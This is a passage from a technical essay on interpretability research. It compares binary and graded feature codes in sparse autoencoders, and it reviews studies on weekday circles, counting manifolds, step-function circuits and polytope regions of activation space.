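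Their autoencoder does not fix the number of active codes at k, so the number can vary from token to token. It computes a value for each code and turns on every code whose value is zero or more. Across a batch of 512 activation vectors, training penalises the entropy of each code, which is zero if the code is always on or always off and larger in between. It also penalises any tendency of codes to turn on together. These penalties favour codes that are rarely on and independent of one another.

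The reconstruction errors in their own results do not fit the claim about information very well:

| Layer | Binary | TopK | ReLU with a penalty on strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (1B model) | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 9 (1B model) | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| 11 (1B model) | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 14 (1B model) | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.00003 |
| 20 (3B model) | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.006 |

The binary autoencoder's error was 25% to 100% larger than TopK's in all five layers. In layer 14, it was more than a thousand times that of the ReLU autoencoder. TopK was also limited to 15 active codes, while the binary autoencoder had no fixed limit. Quirke and colleagues gave both kinds of code the same k, so extra binary codes could not turn on to make up for their fixed strengths.

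The two studies also measured loss differently. Quirke and colleagues put the transcoder into the language model and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Cho and colleagues measured only how close the rebuilt vectors were to the originals, and a small error there does not guarantee good predictions. When their autoencoder compressed activation vectors from layer 5, the squared error was only 0.016, but the average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.68. A later layer that depends on a vector's direction could receive something quite different from the original.

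The absence of overly frequent codes is partly due to how Cho and colleagues define strong activation for their interpretability scores. They treat a code as strongly active when it is far from its average value, so a code that is on for 99% of tokens counts as strongly active when it is off. A code that is on for exactly half of all tokens is always equally far from its average, so it seldom stands out, even though it can carry a full bit per token. The entropy penalty discourages such codes, but this scoring method would make any that remained hard to notice.

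The binary autoencoder had the most codes with at least some recognisable meaning in four of the five layers, but its average interpretability score was below TopK's in all five, for instance 0.360 against 0.440 in layer 11. Cho and colleagues suggest that it finds complex features that are hard to put into words, and point out that its average becomes the best without some low-scoring codes. But removing low scores would raise any method's average. Quirke and colleagues had found binary codes at least as clear as ordinary ones when every code counted equally, so the two studies disagree even on this simpler measure, though they used different scoring methods and language models.

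Cho and colleagues also tested a compromise that shows how much the on-or-off rule had cost. They combined several binary values into one strength, so that two bits gave a code four possible levels (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1) and four bits gave it 16. They kept the number of codes the same. In layer 11 of the smaller model, the results were:

| Bits per strength | Reconstruction error | Codes in regular use | Interpretability score |
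|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0110 | 5,464 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.0077 | 4,195 | 0.371 |
| 3 | 0.0070 | 3,023 | 0.391 |
| 4 | 0.0066 | 2,841 | 0.376 |

Adding just a second bit reduced the error by 30%, so the on-or-off version had lost information that a few levels of strength could restore. From one bit to four, the number of codes in regular use fell by almost half and the interpretability score rose slightly. Cho and colleagues think the binary autoencoder had been splitting continuous features into several codes, and that the extra levels merged these codes again.

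## What happens to features that come in degrees?

Some features vary by degree, such as how favourable a film review is, how deeply a list is nested, or where a date falls in a century. On-or-off codes can record these degrees only by using several codes for one quantity, as Cho and colleagues' binary autoencoder seemed to do. How serious a problem this is depends on how many extra codes each quantity needs and whether people can still interpret them.

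### One quantity with 16 levels

Suppose a layer has to represent how favourable a review is, from 0 to 15, and all levels are equally common. One code with a variable strength is enough. On-or-off codes can do the same job in three ways:

- One code per level: there are 16 codes, and exactly one is on.
- Cumulative codes: there are 15 codes, for "at least 1", "at least 2" and so on up to "at least 15". Level 9 turns on the first nine.
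- Binary digits: there are four codes, worth 8, 4, 2 and 1. Level 9 turns on the 8 and the 1.

The last column of the table gives the number of bits needed to report one quantity of this kind, calculated with Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula for message length. The calculation assumes a dictionary that stores 10,000 such quantities, all in the same way.

| Scheme | Codes | Active on average | Level 7 | Level 8 | Bits |
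|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable strength | 1 | 0.9 | strength 7 | strength 8 | 16 |
| One code per level | 16 | 1 | "7" | "8" | 17 |
| Cumulative codes | 15 | 7.5 | first seven | first eight | 129 |
| Binary digits | 4 | 2 | 4, 2 and 1 | 8 | 31 |

The first two schemes use almost the same number of bits. Naming one of 160,000 codes takes exactly four bits more than naming one of 10,000, and a strength with 16 levels also takes four bits. Using one code per level therefore moves the information from the strength into the choice of code, and gives each level its own label. However, it also makes the dictionary 16 times as long, so there are far fewer examples for learning each code.

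Cumulative codes are also easy to read, and they tolerate errors well, because missing one code changes the level by only one. But each higher level needs another active code, so a codebook that allows only eight, like those on the attention heads in Tamkin and colleagues' experiments, could not represent level 9. The figure of 129 bits is a little too high, because the formula ignores the fact that the highest active code implies all the lower ones. If all 15 codes were the same vector v, level 9 would produce 9·v, exactly what a direction with a strength of 9 produces. However, cumulative codes can match a direction exactly only if they are so alike that no one can tell which of them are on.

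Binary digits need the fewest codes and are the hardest to interpret. The 8 code means "in the upper half", but the 1 code is on for every odd level, from slightly to extremely favourable, and someone who looked at those reviews would not see what they have in common. "Adds 1 to the rating" is a correct description, but hardly anyone would guess it from examples. Levels 7 and 8 share no active codes, and missing the 8 code turns level 9 into level 1.

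With 1,000 levels instead of 16, the three schemes need 1,000, 999 and 10 codes. The readable schemes need a manageable number of codes for a coarse scale but many more for a fine one.

### Two values for every node

OpenAI's researchers tested how much a network depends on degrees in an appendix to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They had trained small models on Python code with most of the weights set to zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, they had also found a small circuit that did the task with a loss of 0.15. This corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They then put a step function at every node of the circuit, where a node is a single neuron or channel:

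output = low if x < (low + high)/2, otherwise high

To find starting values for "low" and "high", they tried cut-offs at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 of the way between a node's smallest and largest activations. They averaged the activations on each side of each cut-off and kept the pair of averages that did the least damage. If a node's activations are 0, 0, 1, 3, 7 and 8, the middle cut-off is 4 and the averages are 1 and 7.5. Training then gradually replaced each node's ordinary output with the step. The low value need not be zero, but this hardly matters, because a node that switches between 1 and 7.5 is the same as a constant 1 plus an on-or-off code with a strength of 6.5.

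The researchers could often make a task binary in this way. They report the average loss over all tasks, not how many circuits kept working, and they describe the results as very noisy. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights tended to tolerate the step functions better. So did models of the same size with more nonzero weights, although the extra weights generally made the circuits larger and harder to interpret. The trade-off in the 16-level example may be one reason, since a larger circuit can divide the levels of a graded quantity among more nodes.

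Some nodes seemed to need more than two values. For example, one circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and writes the average into a single channel, which a later head compares with a threshold. The channel has three meaningful values, for text outside any list, inside one, and inside a nested one. A step function has only two outputs, so it has to merge two of these values. Two cumulative codes could replace the channel, one for text inside at least one list and another for text inside at least two.

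But the channel holds an average over tokens, not a count. Two opening brackets give 0.2 in ten tokens but only 0.05 in 40, which is less than the 0.1 that one bracket gives in ten. The researchers predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did so even with the rest of the network left in place, and its errors followed the strength of this channel. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is unusually good evidence that a strength carries meaning, though it also shows that "nesting depth" was not quite the right description of that meaning.

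Other channels increase steadily in value from the start of a text to its end, which helps attention favour recent tokens. If such a channel had just two values, it could only separate an earlier part of the text from a later one.

### Is the week a ring or seven points?

Some graded features do not lie on a straight line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found circles of weekdays and months by grouping similar codes of sparse autoencoders. Each circle needs a plane, which a single code cannot span at any strength. To test whether models use these circles, the researchers asked them questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the position on the circle to a different day and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average. In early layers, this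 shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire vector.

GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 of the 49 questions right, about as many as guessing would get. So a circle can be present without helping with this task.

This evidence does not show that the points between two days mean anything, because in ordinary text the days sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between. However, "very early on Monday" shifted the representation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time.

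Later work appeared to support this. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes steering along a smooth curve fitted through the activations for each day. Steering along the curve moved the model's answers through the days in order, while steering in a straight line produced unnatural mixtures of answers. A straight line cuts across the circle. If the days are evenly spaced, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 22% as far from the centre as either day.

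Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute the continuous reading in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They moved the weekday representation around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and measured the effect near the output. Steps between days had a much larger effect than steps close to a day. When they intervened at layer 28 instead, the change was smooth, probably because few layers remained to sharpen it. The earlier steering experiment also used a late intervention, and when Gupta and colleagues intervened at layer 2 on the same prompts, they found the same step-like pattern.

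They also looked for something that might occupy the gaps:

- Time of day: clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "notably dusty" moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the ring moved it by one to two hours.
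- Uncertainty: in sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the representation stayed near one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the ring. With an even split, it was 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain.
- Ordinary web text: the preceding words shifted all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues had subtracted this common shift, the days formed seven separate clusters.

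The intervention on the hour is more convincing evidence than the step-like pattern, because it directly tests whether the ring carries the time of day. Part of the step-like pattern came from the model's scores for the weekday names, and researchers do not fully understand why networks have regions where small changes make little difference. Weekdays are also an easy case for discreteness, since there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

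Even this result doesn't clearly favour features as points. As confidence falls, a day keeps its angle but moves towards the centre, which looks like a direction with variable strength. Gupta and colleagues measured this movement but did not test whether later layers use it. If later layers don't use it, seven points would be enough to represent the days.

A list of seven codes would also leave out the order of the days. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the position of each code holds information that descriptions of the codes miss. For example, if the codes for the 16 levels lay on an arc, their order would determine whether the next layer could detect "at least 8" with one threshold, just as the order of the coloured shapes on a circle did.

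### Quantities without natural steps

Character counts and positions in space are harder tests than weekdays. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires it to track the number of characters so far. They found that the counts lie along a curve, and that families of sparse codes divide this curve into pieces. They compared the codes to place cells, brain cells that each respond to one location.

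T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports codes in openly available models that respond most strongly at one position and more weakly on either side. Automatically written labels often missed the role of these codes in counting. This is similar to having one code per level, except that neighbouring codes overlap and their strengths vary.

The discrete pieces an autoencoder finds may come from the autoencoder itself rather than the network. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 codes trained on points from a continuous circle. The codes divided the circle into arcs, and using more codes reduced the loss slightly. In a real model, these extra codes might take the place of codes for rarer features.

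The error from fixed strengths is also easy to calculate on a circle. Suppose evenly spaced on-or-off codes lie on a circle of radius 1 and only one can be active at a time. The largest distance from a point on the circle to its nearest code is 0.77 with four codes, 0.39 with eight and 0.13 with 24. If strengths can vary and two codes can be active at once, four codes can reconstruct every point exactly.

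Some graded quantities lie on shapes other than closed curves. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes temperatures as lying along a line in Llama-3.1-8B and colours on a curved surface. One code with a variable strength suits the line but not the surface. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model predicted a distribution, and the graded quantity was its mean, which ranged from 300 to 700. Steering in a straight line pushed the predictions far from any distribution of the right shape, while steering along the fitted curve kept them much closer. This shows that the curve matters, but the weekday example shows that steering along a curve can work well even when the positions between its main points have no meaning.

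The best evidence for discrete features comes from position, a quantity that seems to require continuous ones. *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that compresses and rebuilds three-dimensional objects. The network represents each object by 4,096 vectors, each tied to a point on the object. Most of the codes that a sparse autoencoder found were active in stripes along one axis and seemed to be either on or off, even though three graded features, one for each axis, could give a point's position. Some codes were active in several separate stripes, like the binary code worth 2 in the 16-level example, which is on for levels 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14 and 15.

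Miao and colleagues then weakened individual codes in steps of 5% and measured the error in the rebuilt object. They did this for 16 codes in each of 53,000 objects, or 848,000 times in total. The error usually changed slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and this S-shape was sharpest for the codes with the largest effects. In one example, parts of the object disappeared and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding across. Replacing one position code with another moved a part to a new region without changing its shape.

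For the codes with the largest effects, the error rose fastest at about half strength, where one would put a threshold between off and on. For those with small effects, it rose fastest at a lower or higher strength, depending on the code. Miao and colleagues speculate that the network shifts interference onto the features that matter least.

These results show that the part of the network that rebuilds the object responds in steps. They are weaker evidence that the codes themselves have only two natural strengths, because a network can respond in steps to a continuous input. The autoencoder may also have cut continuous positions into stripes, as it does with a circle. Miao and colleagues offer an explanation based on training, in which a code's vector changes in proportion to its strength, so codes that are usually strong learn fastest. But this would also be true of any network that adds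 codes together, including the one with the graded bracket channel. The researchers studied only one model and call for tests on others.

In both the weekday and 3D experiments, however, the network responded little to small changes around the usual values and strongly to changes between them, as expected from the rounding layers in Hänni and colleagues' theory. A layer could hold a graded value that later layers treat as one of a few states, as the bracket circuit does with its threshold.

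### Regions of activation space

Black, Sharkey and colleagues, then at the company Conjecture, proposed in 2022 that the basic unit should be a region of activation space rather than a point or a direction. Each ReLU neuron in a later layer is on for vectors on one side of a flat boundary and off for vectors on the other. Together, these boundaries divide the space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within one polytope, the same neurons are on, so those later layers act as a single linear map plus a constant.

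For example, suppose that the next layer has three neurons, which turn on when x1 is above 0.5, when x2 is above 0.5 and when x1 + x2 is above 1.5. The three boundaries divide the plane into seven regions, and we can label each one by which neurons are on. The vector (1, 0.2) has the label 1, 0, 0. Tripling it gives (3, 0.6), which has the same direction but the label 1, 1, 1. The features-as-directions view does not specify how far along a ray a feature keeps its meaning. One possible answer is that it does so until the ray crosses a boundary.

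The regional view also allows for degrees. A feature is a group of neighbouring regions that the network treats similarly, and its strength can vary freely inside each region. In one of Black and colleagues' examples, enlarging the activations for a picture of a cougar made an image-recognition network classify it as a similar animal, a cheetah.

Black and colleagues tested the idea by grouping activation vectors from that network and from GPT-2. Most groups had a single clear meaning, such as DNA sequences or a particular emotion. Grouping the on-or-off labels of the regions also worked. These labels contain no strengths, but a long label confines a vector to a small region and so preserves much of the information about its size.

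In the same experiments, Black and colleagues also searched for directions with a standard method, and the ones they found had largely consistent meanings too. Regions therefore seem to refine the directions view more than they replace it. Regions are also hard to use as an explanation, because their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The label that specifies a region exactly is thousands of digits long and does not separate "month name" from "French text" when both are present. GPT-2's activation function is smooth, so the boundaries between regions are only approximate in that model.

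### Binary and graded codes in one dictionary

A simpler compromise is to let some codes vary and fix the rest. "Month name" could be on or off, "favourable review" could have a free strength, and the weekdays could have seven fixed codes in a shared plane. If it turned out that a feature really did fill a plane, it could have two strengths. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* proposes a version of superposition that allows this:

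a = V1·f1 + V2·f2 + ...

Each f is a short list of strengths, and each V is a matrix with one column per strength. In an ordinary code, each V has only one column, so each f is a single strength. An on-or-off code also limits that strength to 0 or 1.

A mixed dictionary, in which only some codes vary in strength, would leave less room for hidden information than one in which all of them do. If only three of 20 active codes are graded, with 16 levels each, their strengths can carry 12 bits per token, compared with 80 if all 20 were graded. A researcher would also have three strengths per token to explain instead of 20.

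The hard part is deciding which codes should vary in degree. Cho and colleagues gave all their codes the same number of levels, so the lower error they found does not show whether most codes needed the extra levels or only a few. The test on weight-sparse transformers put step functions at all the nodes of a circuit at once, so its average loss has the same limitation. Converting one node at a time and recording the loss would identify the nodes that need more than two values, although two nodes that can substitute for each other might both look dispensable when tested separately.

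We would then need to explain each graded code's strength as well as its presence. The bracket circuit is an example of how to test such an explanation. "Nesting depth" and "opening brackets per token" both describe the channel well in short lists, but only the second predicts that the model will fail on long lists.
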